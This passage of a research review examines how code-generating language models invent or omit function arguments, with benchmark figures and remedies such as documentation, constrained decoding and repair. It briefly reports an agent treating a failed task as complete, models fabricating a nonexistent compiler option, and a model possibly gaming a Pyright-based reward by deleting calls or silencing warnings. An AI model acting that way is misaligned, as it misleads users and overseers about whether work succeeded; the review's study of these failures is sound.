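| Claude 3 | 21.0% | 30.1% | 6.3% | None |
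| GPT-4 | 20.4% | 36.6% | 7.5% | None |
| GPT-3.5 | 22.4% | 35.7% | 8.0% | None |
| Qwen3 8B | 24.0% | 31.8% | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.4% | 44.9% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

On BigCodeBench, the calculation reproduces the published shares for the two small models, which supports the estimates for the others. It is less accurate on other benchmarks. On Odex it gives 12.0% for Gemma, more than twice the published 5.4%. On DS-1000 it gives GPT-4 only about 19 programs with an imaginary feature, but the hand-checked sample the researchers describe would include about 50. The BigCodeBench estimates of 6% to 8% are therefore the most reliable for the larger models.

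Even those figures overstate how often models invent arguments. Only 6% of the hand-checked failures on BigCodeBench were plain conflicts with a library's definitions. If that share applied to GPT-4, such conflicts would affect about one response in 200. The true number could be higher, because some invented arguments may be among the failures that the annotators attributed to data flow.

### Common and rare functions in 2024

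CloudAPIBench shows how much the rate depends on the function. Jain and colleagues counted how often each function's name appeared in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code, and used the counts to sort the tasks into three groups. The table gives the share of valid calls in each group for the largest model from each family.

| Model | Common (over 100 appearances) | Medium (11 to 100) | Rare (10 or fewer) |
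|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.66% | 78.67% | 38.58% |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 90.24% | 70.00% | 34.83% |
| Granite-Code-20B | 87.80% | 69.33% | 32.21% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 88.78% | 57.33% | 24.72% |
| CodeGemma-7B | 87.80% | 52.67% | 12.36% |

The five models are within six percentage points of each other on common functions but 26 points apart on rare ones. GPT-4o scored 90% on HumanEval, a test of general programming, so programming skill did not make up for missing knowledge of a library.

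On rare functions, 33.54% of GPT-4o's failures were wrong uses of the right function. The percentages imply that this happened in 55 of its 267 calls in the rare group, or 21%. Invented arguments could account for at most that share, because the class also includes missing arguments.

Even when the models named the right function, they often got its arguments wrong. GPT-4o named the right function in 158 of the 267 tasks involving rare functions, but got the arguments wrong in 35% of those 158. CodeGemma got the arguments wrong in 72% of the tasks where it named the right function.

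### Invented and missing arguments in real code

Zhuo and colleagues report invented and missing arguments separately, but only for completions that differed from the original human code. Among those completions in Python, annotators found that 23% to 31% had an invented argument and 25% to 29% were missing an argument. They judged another 20% to 34% acceptable.

The study also reports how often each model's arguments matched the human code exactly, so the figures can be converted into shares of all completions:

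| Model and language | Differed from human code | Hallucinated, share of all | Missing, share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Python | 19.8% | 4.6% | 5.0% |
| StarCoder-7B, Python | 22.9% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| GitHub Copilot, Python | 34.8% | 8.7% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Java | 36.5% | 12.2% | 4.7% |
| GitHub Copilot, Java | 46.1% | 18.0% | 6.9% |
| StarCoder-7B, Java | 55.7% | 24.1% | 8.4% |

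In Python, missing arguments were about as common as hallucinated ones. A checker that looked only for unknown names would overlook a large share of these errors.

The study's "hallucinated parameters" include made-up values, which must make up most of the Java figures. The Python figures presumably include many too, which would put the rate of invented keywords below the 5% to 9% in the table. All three models date from 2024 or earlier.

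### Different models fail on the same calls

In the same study, all three models failed to match the human code in 278 of 3,000 cases when they had to fill in a missing Python function name. If the models had failed independently, their separate failure rates would have produced only about 39 shared failures. Some shared failures may be cases where the human programmer made an unusual choice that nobody could guess. But Dasu and colleagues found a similar pattern without comparing against human code. The request explained 34% of the variation in outcomes, and the choice of model only 15%. Much of the cause therefore seems to lie in what models are asked to do and in the public code they learn from.

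### Rarity in the training data

The leading explanation is that models invent details of functions they have rarely seen. All 12 models tested on CloudAPIBench did worse as functions became rarer. Within each frequency group, the researchers chose functions with varying numbers of required arguments, so the rare ones should not have been inherently harder to call. Documentation helped most with rare functions, as one would expect if the models lacked the information.

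The evidence is limited because the counts come from one public collection, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how often GPT-4o saw each function in training. Rare functions are also often new, so some may have appeared after a model's training ended.

Rare arguments could also explain mistakes with common functions. `complete_lifecycle_action` is in the common group, but `LifecycleActionToken`, the optional argument that CodeGemma got wrong, may appear in only a few of the calls to it. Fan and colleagues similarly suggest that the share of faulty function calls on HalluHard is high because function names appear all over the web, while details of how a function behaves often appear only in its documentation.

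They also treat the lower error rates in Python as evidence that rarity contributes to hallucination. GPT-5.2 without reasoning hallucinated in 23% of Python responses and 44% of responses in Elixir, a much less common language. Part of that gap may be judging error if the judge had trouble finding documentation for Elixir packages.

Wu, He and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Framework for Evaluating API-oriented Code Generation in Large Language Models*, found the same link to popularity in Java. They asked ChatGPT and two open models to list up to five methods for each of 2,397 classes in Java's standard library. The paper describes 58% to 84% of the listed methods as nonexistent, but that includes real methods listed with a wrong signature, such as one incorrect parameter type. A method counted as correct only if its name, return type, and the number and types of its parameters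 all matched the documentation.

### Names borrowed from related functions

Some invented arguments are real names in the wrong place, like `suffixes` in the example from Miranda-Pena and colleagues:

```python
pd.DataFrame(df, columns=df.columns, suffixes=('_d', '_z'))
```

The `suffixes` argument belongs to `merge`, which joins two tables and uses it to distinguish columns that share a name. The model may have drawn on code from its training that merges tables. The `nullable` argument in the Delulu benchmark is similar, but a model was told to invent it.

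The evidence that models borrow parameter names from other functions is mostly examples. The closest systematic evidence is about function names. Cipollone and colleagues found that when a model chose the wrong function, it usually chose a real one from the same library. They have no matching category for parameters, so they count borrowed names as "unknown", along with names that exist nowhere. Researchers could separate the two by searching for each unknown name in the library's other signatures. If borrowing is common, many of the names should appear there, especially in functions that programmers often use with the one being called.

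### Old versions

Outdated names are a proven cause but apparently a smaller one, since GPT-5.5 used fewer parameters from other library versions than unknown parameters. In the study by Cipollone and colleagues, scores on functions that never changed stayed nearly flat from the oldest library version to the newest, while scores on functions that did change fell towards the newest releases. Even the strongest models scored 5 to 10 points lower on the functions that changed.

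Larger models did better overall but still declined. Three sizes of Qwen3.5, from 35 billion to 397 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), declined at almost the same rate. The researchers also found that the decline was not explained by how close a release was to the end of a model's training data.

Rarity may also be part of this cause. People have had less time to write public code for a new release than for an old one, so training data contains many more examples of the old signature.

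### Requests that assume a feature exists

Sometimes the invented name comes from the request. Dasu and colleagues wrote 270 requests that nobody could fulfil, many because they named something that did not exist. The models produced code with no real basis for 54% of these requests and refused 31%. For control requests, which were slightly edited versions that could be fulfilled, the rate of baseless code was 5%. The gap partly reflects the scoring, since almost any attempt at an impossible task counts as a hallucination, but it still shows that models often write code based on a false premise.

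The models hallucinated less often when a request looked suspicious. They invented code for 94% of requests that named a plausible but nonexistent JavaScript package, compared with 14% of those that misspelled a real package. Requests presented as examples for internal documentation led to hallucinations 64% of the time, compared with 43% for requests from someone learning the language. Each request appeared with only one wording, so the comparison is between different tasks, but the order stayed the same after the researchers adjusted for task type.

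The rate was lower for larger models, especially on requests that broke a known mathematical or technical limit, where it fell from 84% for the smallest group of models to 32% for the largest. On nonexistent packages and features, it fell only from 88% to 61%.

The benchmark has no category for invented keyword arguments. Its closest category is made-up compiler options, which also change how an existing tool behaves. One request asked for a Rust program compiled with `-Zsecure-runtime`, an option that does not exist, and 16 of the 17 models complied. gpt-oss 120B even specified which special version of the compiler the option supposedly needed and added a troubleshooting table. A request to call `json.loads` "with the `ignore_comments` option" presumably carries a similar risk, but the study did not test a request of this kind.

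A smaller experiment in the HalluHard paper had the opposite result. Fan and colleagues asked models short factual questions about artworks and research papers, some obscure and some fabricated. The models declined to answer more often about the fabricated items and made more mistakes about the obscure ones. The researchers suggest that training data contains enough about an obscure item to encourage a guess, but not enough for a correct answer. The results may differ from Dasu and colleagues' because the models were different, or because Fan and colleagues asked questions instead of assigning tasks. A real function whose parameters a model has only partly learned is more like the obscure items than the fabricated ones, so models may be especially prone to guessing those parameters.

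### What a model's probabilities reveal

A model writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Jain and colleagues tested whether low probabilities indicate a bad call. They defined a model's confidence in a call as the lowest probability among the tokens of the function's name.

Suppose a name consists of three tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.55. Its confidence is the lowest of the three, 0.55. The average, 0.84, would hide the doubtful token. Across several models, calls with higher confidence were more often valid, so a low value is a useful warning before the call runs.

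Low confidence does not identify every faulty call, however. In a later experiment, the researchers flagged a call if its function was missing from an index of real functions or if the model's confidence was below 0.8. For GPT-4o, this flagged 135 of the 267 calls in the rare group (50.56%). The index alone would catch the 87 calls to nonexistent functions, leaving at most 48 flags for other calls. But GPT-4o also made 77 faulty calls to functions that do exist, including 55 with wrong arguments. Even if all 48 flags were correct, at least 29 of those 77 calls were missed.

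The measure leaves out the arguments because an acceptable argument can still have a low probability. A model that writes a placeholder for the name of a server group might choose `"my-group"`, `"web-servers"` or hundreds of other acceptable strings, so each gets a low probability. The researchers distinguish this uncertainty, which comes from having many good options, from uncertainty caused by a lack of knowledge.

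Parameter names have fewer valid options than values do, but the problem remains. The three required arguments of `complete_lifecycle_action` can come in any order, so a model that knows the function might give each name a one-in-three chance of coming first. After the last required argument, it can close the parentheses or add an optional argument. A better measure might add up the probabilities of all the names valid at that point. A low total would mean that the model was likely to produce a name the function does not accept. But calculating the total requires the function's signature, and anyone who has the signature can test the finished call directly by binding the call's arguments to it.

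Wu and colleagues combined model confidence with popularity and other factors to predict which of the Java methods listed by MagiCoder, one of the open models, were wrong. Their classifier reached an F1 score of 0.96 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). Most of the listed methods were wrong, which makes a high score easier to reach. If 84% were wrong, the highest rate in the study, a classifier that rejected every method would score 0.91.

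## Do documentation, constrained generation and repair prevent invented arguments?

If models invent arguments because they never learned the real names, the simplest remedy is to put those names in the prompt. This works well when the prompt contains the right function's parameters, but can do harm when it contains another function's.

### Which part of the documentation helps

Jain and colleagues tested this remedy in 2024, in the study that introduced CloudAPIBench. The model first drafts the call. A search program then uses the draft to find AWS and Azure documentation for similar functions and adds it to the prompt. Finally, the model writes the call again.

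The researchers used a search that always returned the right page, then cut the page down in different ways to find which part matters. They tested StarCoder2-3B, a small open model.

| Added to the prompt | Average length in tokens | Valid calls |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 41.80% |
| Function name | 36 | 52.73% |
| Description | 79 | 53.22% |
| Function name with lists of required and optional arguments | 53 | 86.82% |
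| Description and argument lists | 95 | 87.14% |
| Full documentation | 685 | 88.75% |

The argument lists gave nearly all the benefit of the full page in about a thirteenth of the length. Knowing which function to call added only 11 percentage points, so most of the gain came from the argument names.

However, the comparison favours short prompts because the benchmark checks only whether a call binds. An argument list would have given CodeGemma the name `LifecycleActionToken`, but the model would have needed the longer page to learn that the value must be a 36-character identifier from a notification.

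### When the search finds the wrong page

Real searches make mistakes, so Jain and colleagues also built one that returned the right page only half the time. With it, StarCoder2-3B's share of valid calls rose from 12% to 46% on rare functions but fell from 84% to 67% on common ones, which it could usually call correctly without documentation. The search had to be right more than 80% of the time for documentation not to reduce valid calls on common functions.

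GPT-4o's score fell the most with the unreliable search, dropping 39 points on common functions, compared with 18 to 26 for the other large models. It scored 55%, 53% and 48% on common, medium and rare functions, all close to the 50% of cases in which the page was right. Scores like these would be expected if GPT-4o nearly always used the function on the page, whether or not it was correct. The prompt told it to use the information "as reference", so a model that follows instructions well may be especially easy to mislead.

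The remedy is to search only when the draft looks doubtful. Jain and colleagues added documentation only if the draft showed one of the warning signs described earlier, a function missing from their index or low confidence in its name. These are GPT-4o's results with the same unreliable search:

| Functions | No documentation | Always | Only when in doubt | How often it searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
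| Common | 93.7% | 54.6% | 94.2% | 3.4% |
| Medium | 78.7% | 53.3% | 82.0% | 9.3% |
| Rare | 38.6% | 47.9% | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| All | 66.4% | 51.5% | 74.6% | Not given |

Selective search raised the overall scores of the four other large models by 7 to 16 points, but neither warning sign covers the arguments. Since the index already holds each function's argument lists, a better trigger would also try to bind the draft call's arguments to those lists, and look up that exact function if binding failed.

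*Knowledge boundary probing and demand-guided intervention for LLM-based power system code generation* (2026) describes a method that measures in advance which functions are outside a model's knowledge, then supplies documentation for the relevant library version. The measurement does not depend on the model's confidence while it writes a particular call.

### Documentation for newer functions

Documentation should matter most for functions released after a model's training. *Agent-Diff* (2026) tests agents on tasks with online business services, and finds that relevant documentation raises the overall pass rate. For example, the file-storage service Box added functions in July 2025 that let programs organise content into shared "hubs". Without documentation, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, tried an older feature called Collections, got empty responses and treated the task as complete.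 With documentation, it used the right functions. Documentation helped less on tasks with many separate requirements, where knowing the functions is only part of the work.

Documentation can also replace invented arguments with unnecessary ones. Maninger and colleagues gave models descriptions of five operations from a web service and asked them to complete a request whose address was already correct. On their main set of tasks, the descriptions reduced the number of programs with illegal arguments by 60%, but the share of fully correct requests fell slightly. Many models started adding optional arguments that the task did not need.

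A common unnecessary argument was `opt_pretty`, which makes responses from the project-management service Asana easier for people to read. Every Asana operation accepts it, so it appeared in all five retrieved descriptions. The search used the task description even though the prompt already contained the operation's address. Looking up that address would have avoided retrieving four irrelevant descriptions, and perhaps prevented some of the unnecessary arguments.

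A model may also fail to use the list of valid functions it receives. In a preliminary test reported in *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), four small models completed calls to a company's own Java code. Their hallucination rate averaged 85% without help and 44% when the prompt contained references to the valid functions.

### Blocking invalid names

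Constrained generation makes it impossible to disregard the list. Before the model chooses each token, a program works out which tokens could still lead to a valid call and sets the probability of every other token to zero. If *p*(*t*) is the model's probability for token *t*, and *m*(*t*) is 1 for an allowed token and 0 for a blocked one, the new probability is:

*p*′(*t*) = *m*(*t*) × *p*(*t*) ÷ Σ *m*(*u*) × *p*(*u*)

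The sum runs over all tokens *u*, so the new probabilities add up to 1.

CodeGemma's call to `complete_lifecycle_action` had already passed `LifecycleHookName`, `AutoScalingGroupName` and `LifecycleActionResult` when the model began a fourth argument name with `Lifecycle`. Suppose it gives `Hook` a probability of 0.90 as the next piece and `Action` 0.08. The only unused parameter that begins with `Lifecycle` is `LifecycleActionToken`, so the program blocks `Hook`, and the probability of `Action` rises to 1. By the same rule, `Token` must follow, which completes a real argument name.

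Even if the model could use only valid argument names, the argument would probably still have the wrong value, because a list of names doesn't stop the model from writing `"my-lifecycle-hook-token"`. The name becomes more certain only because the constraint rules out the alternatives. Blocking tokens one at a time can also push a model into text it would never have chosen. Once it has written `Lifecycle`, for example, it can no longer choose `InstanceId` or end the call.

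A constraint can also enforce required arguments by blocking the closing parenthesis until the call has supplied them all. The method needs access to the model's token probabilities, so outside researchers could not apply it to GPT-4o. It also can't block invented argument names when a function accepts `**kwargs`, because the signature allows any name.

### A grammar for Python libraries

The evidence from Python is mixed. Miranda-Pena and colleagues used the grammar described earlier, built from library documentation, to constrain the code that three small models generated. The table shows the shares of all programs before and after the restriction.

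| Benchmark | Model | With an "imaginary feature" | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | Gemma 2 2B | 10.4% → 12.6% | 5.9% → 6.3% |
| | Granite 3B | 10.4% → 6.7% | 8.9% → 6.5% |
| | Qwen3 8B | 6.7% → 6.6% | 34.2% → 29.9% |
| Odex | Gemma 2 2B | 5.4% → 4.8% | 23.5% → 20.8% |
| | Granite 3B | 8.9% → 8.2% | 18.0% → 18.6% |
| | Qwen3 8B | 6.0% → 4.4% | 33.2% → 28.3% |
| BigCodeBench | Gemma 2 2B | 22.2% → 18.1% | 10.0% → 11.5% |
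| | Granite 3B | 18.4% → 21.2% | 16.0% → 12.7% |
| | Qwen3 8B | 7.6% → 8.2% | 40.9% → 38.5% |

Imaginary features became less common in six of the nine cases, but correct programs also became less common in six. The paper summarizes the benefit as a reduction of 0.7 points on Odex and 3.7 on DS-1000, but those figures match only Granite's results. The average response time rose from 22 seconds to about 35.

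Part of the problem is that the grammar misses some library calls and rejects some real names, as it did when checking finished code. The measure also counts many crashes with other causes.

A grammar constraint can limit a model to real parameters, but it cannot ensure that the model chooses the right ones. In the horizontal stem plot example from the section on library versions, the model passed `use_line_collection` without the grammar. With the grammar, it passed `linefmt`, `markerfmt` and `basefmt`, which are all real parameters of `plt.stem`, but the plot was still vertical.

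### A list of valid methods in Java

Chen and colleagues' system, MARIN, gives the model better context and constrains what it can generate. It analyses a Java project to find which methods the code can call at the point where the model is writing. It puts these methods in the prompt, along with outlines of related files. It also arranges their names in a prefix tree, where names that start with the same tokens share a branch, and the model can only generate method names that are in the tree. In the paper's example, a model without the tree calls `getReact` on an object whose class has no such method, while the tree contains the right method, `willReact`.

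MARIN controls arguments much less strictly. It records only whether a method takes any arguments, then forces the call's parentheses to be empty or non-empty to match. This would prevent a call from passing a value to a method that takes none, but not from passing the wrong values or the wrong number of them.

The researchers tested six models on 416 calls from 98 recent projects. In the 221 cases where the call came early in a function, MARIN lowered the average hallucination rate from 70% to 17%. Adding similar code from the project, a common alternative, lowered it only to 56%. Most of MARIN's improvement came from the context. When the prompt already included the full context, the constraint lowered the rate by about 12 more points. MARIN added only about 0.02 seconds per call.

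A rate of 17% is surprising for a system that can write only valid method names, and it probably reflects how the paper counts hallucinations. For every model and technique it tests, the hallucination rate and the share of calls whose method name matches the human code add up to between 100% and 104%. The paper therefore seems to count as hallucinations almost all calls that use a different method from the human code, including calls to real methods that do a different job, which a list of valid names cannot prevent.

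### Constraints for web services

Constrained generation has succeeded most clearly where the specification is complete and the exact start of the call is known. Maninger and colleagues wrote a program that turns a service's OpenAPI specification into text patterns. After the model writes the request type, the patterns allow only addresses that support it, and then only that operation's arguments, with values of the right type. They also block repeated arguments and stop the model from ending the argument list before it includes every required one.

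This reduced illegal arguments to zero for every open model the researchers could restrict. When the prompt already contained the right address, the average share of correct requests on the main tasks rose from 26% to 57%. When the model also had to choose the operation, it rose from 13% to 28%. (The paper's headline gains of 143% and 209% are larger than these averages imply, perhaps because they average each model's own relative gain, which gives weak models more influence.)

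Even with the right address and no illegal arguments, more than two-fifths of the requests were wrong. The model could leave out an optional argument that the task needed, add an unnecessary one, or give a real argument the wrong value.

Fewer programs ran, with the share falling from 98% to 85% when the address was supplied. The prototype also generated code 67% to 76% more slowly, although the researchers cite other software that applies constraints with almost no slowdown. On 28 tasks from real projects, the gain was smaller because the models already did fairly well. With the address supplied, 3 of 23 models did worse on these tasks.

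Combining the constraint with documentation gave the highest individual scores, but when the address was supplied, the average was 14% lower than with the constraint alone. This was because the documentation again encouraged unnecessary arguments, which the constraint allowed.

With the address supplied, the restricted Code Llama 70B, an open model from Meta, got 72% of requests right in the paper, compared with 59% for an unrestricted GPT-4o. But Maninger and colleagues had reported 77% for GPT-4o on the same 395 tasks in 2025. The newer paper attributes differences from the earlier results to minor changes in the prompt and software. If such changes can move a score by 18 points, they could also change which model ranks higher.

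### Repairing code after a warning

A developer can also ask a model to repair errors after they occur. Miranda-Pena and colleagues gave o3-mini each failed program, along with the error, and asked for a fix. They tried this with messages from mypy, messages from Pyright and no static tool.

More programs ran after repair, but many still gave wrong answers. Without a static tool, the share of GPT-4's DS-1000 programs that ran rose from 76.8% to 85.3%, while the share that passed the tests rose only from 47.7% to 49.3%. Repair helped more on Odex, where the share of programs that ran rose by 10.5 points and the share that were correct rose by 8 points. The static tools' messages often didn't help. On BigCodeBench, mypy's messages barely improved GPT-4's programs, as expected given how few of the errors it flagged.

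The paper concludes that imaginary features are hard to repair, because on Odex they often made up a larger share of the errors left after repair. But their share can rise even when their number falls. Suppose 100 programs fail, 20 because of an imaginary feature. If a repair fixes 50 of the other 80 and 5 of the 20, 45 failures remain, 15 of them from imaginary features. The share has risen from 20% to 33%, although there are five fewer cases.

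Multiplying the two published figures, as in the previous section, gives a rough count. These are the results on Odex when o3-mini had no static tool:

| Code written by | Programs that failed | Imaginary features among failures | Implied share of all programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 43.0% → 32.5% | 13.7% → 16.0% | 5.9% → 5.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 50.6% → 30.6% | 23.8% → 51.0% | 12.0% → 15.6% |
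| Granite 3B | 53.7% → 49.7% | 24.0% → 46.6% | 12.9% → 23.2% |

For GPT-4, the number of cases fell slightly. For Gemma and Granite it seems to have risen, perhaps because fixing one fault let the program run far enough to reach an invented call, or because o3-mini added new ones. These increases are uncertain because the calculation is less reliable on Odex than on BigCodeBench.

The results on DS-1000 contradict the paper's conclusion. Imaginary features fell as a share of the remaining errors for all six models and all three repair methods. For GPT-4's code, the share dropped from 8.1% to 1.9%, and the number of failures fell too. Repair can therefore remove many imaginary features, at least when the task is well specified.

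A repaired program may run but no longer do what the rejected argument was meant to do, as would happen if the repair only deleted `LifecycleHookToken` from CodeGemma's call. A repair prompt should therefore include the function's signature and ask the model what the argument was for.

Ashik and colleagues found that a model can correct some of its own code when given the documentation. They prompted models to check their drafts for outdated functions, missing required arguments and "unsupported or invented arguments", and to rewrite any draft that failed. Combined with prompting the model to reason before writing, this self-check raised the share of programs that ran by 11 percentage points. The self-check contributed more than the reasoning did.

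### Repairs judged by resemblance

Zhuo and colleagues report larger gains for their repair method, Dr.Fix, but they compared the corrected code with the original human code instead of running it, so their results measure something different. Dr.Fix asks a model to detect and classify a misuse, explain why it is wrong and then propose a correction, with two worked examples at each stage.

The test set contained 103 cases with faulty Python arguments. GPT-4o exactly matched the human code in 11 of them with a single repair prompt and in 38 with Dr.Fix. Qwen2.5-Coder rose from 10 to 56. Nearly all of the improvement came from Dr.Fix's separate stages, since GPT-4o still reached 34 and Qwen2.5-Coder 52 without the classification scheme and worked examples.

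Exact matching rejects valid alternatives, so these counts probably understate the number of working repairs. The paper's other measures can give high scores to repairs that don't work. GPT-4o's simple repairs scored 84.8 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures overlapping sequences of words or symbols, even though only 11 matched exactly. Replacing `LifecycleHookToken` with another invented name would leave most of the text the same, so a high BLEU score is poor evidence that a repair worked.

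### Agents that check their own calls

Coding agents can look up, check and repair calls themselves. Many of the newer ones use a language server, a program that analyses a project in the background and supplies code editors with definitions and warnings. *SWE-Master* (2026) gives its agent a tool that uses a language server to find where a function is defined, its parameters and its return type. If the server reads the project's installed libraries, these details match the version the program will use, and the agent avoids unreliable searches and outdated documentation.

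However, an agent that is confident about a wrong name may not ask. *openJiuwen* (2026) therefore sends warnings automatically after the agent changes the code. The system ranks them, removes duplicates and limits how many the agent sees from each file and in total, so that an old project with hundreds of warnings doesn't fill the prompt. Like other static checks, it gives no warning about an invented argument when the server cannot resolve the call.

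Running the code catches some errors that static checks miss, but the agent then has to recover from each failure. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,398 recorded runs of a coding agent for actions that relied on something nonexistent, such as a missing file or module. When the agent recovered from such a failed command, it typically needed three more steps and about 22,000 tokens. In 30% of cases, it never successfully retried the command.

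Their tool checks files, imports and imported names before the agent acts. In a controlled test, agents given the tool's warnings corrected 95% of the flagged actions, which suggests that a message identifying the exact fault is usually enough for an agent to fix it. The result applies only indirectly to invented arguments, because the researchers list library-call arguments among the things their tool misses. A binding check could also run before the agent acts, wherever the tool can identify the function and its signature.

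Checks can also shape a model during training. *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback* (2025) proposes turning Pyright's output into a reward, a number the model is trained to increase. The model gets feedback after each step, such as finding a definition or editing a file, instead of one reward at the end of a task. A model trained this way could learn to look up a signature before writing a call. But if the reward depends only on the number of warnings, the model could also learn to delete the call or add a comment that makes Pyright ignore the line. The reward should therefore also depend on tests that the model cannot change.
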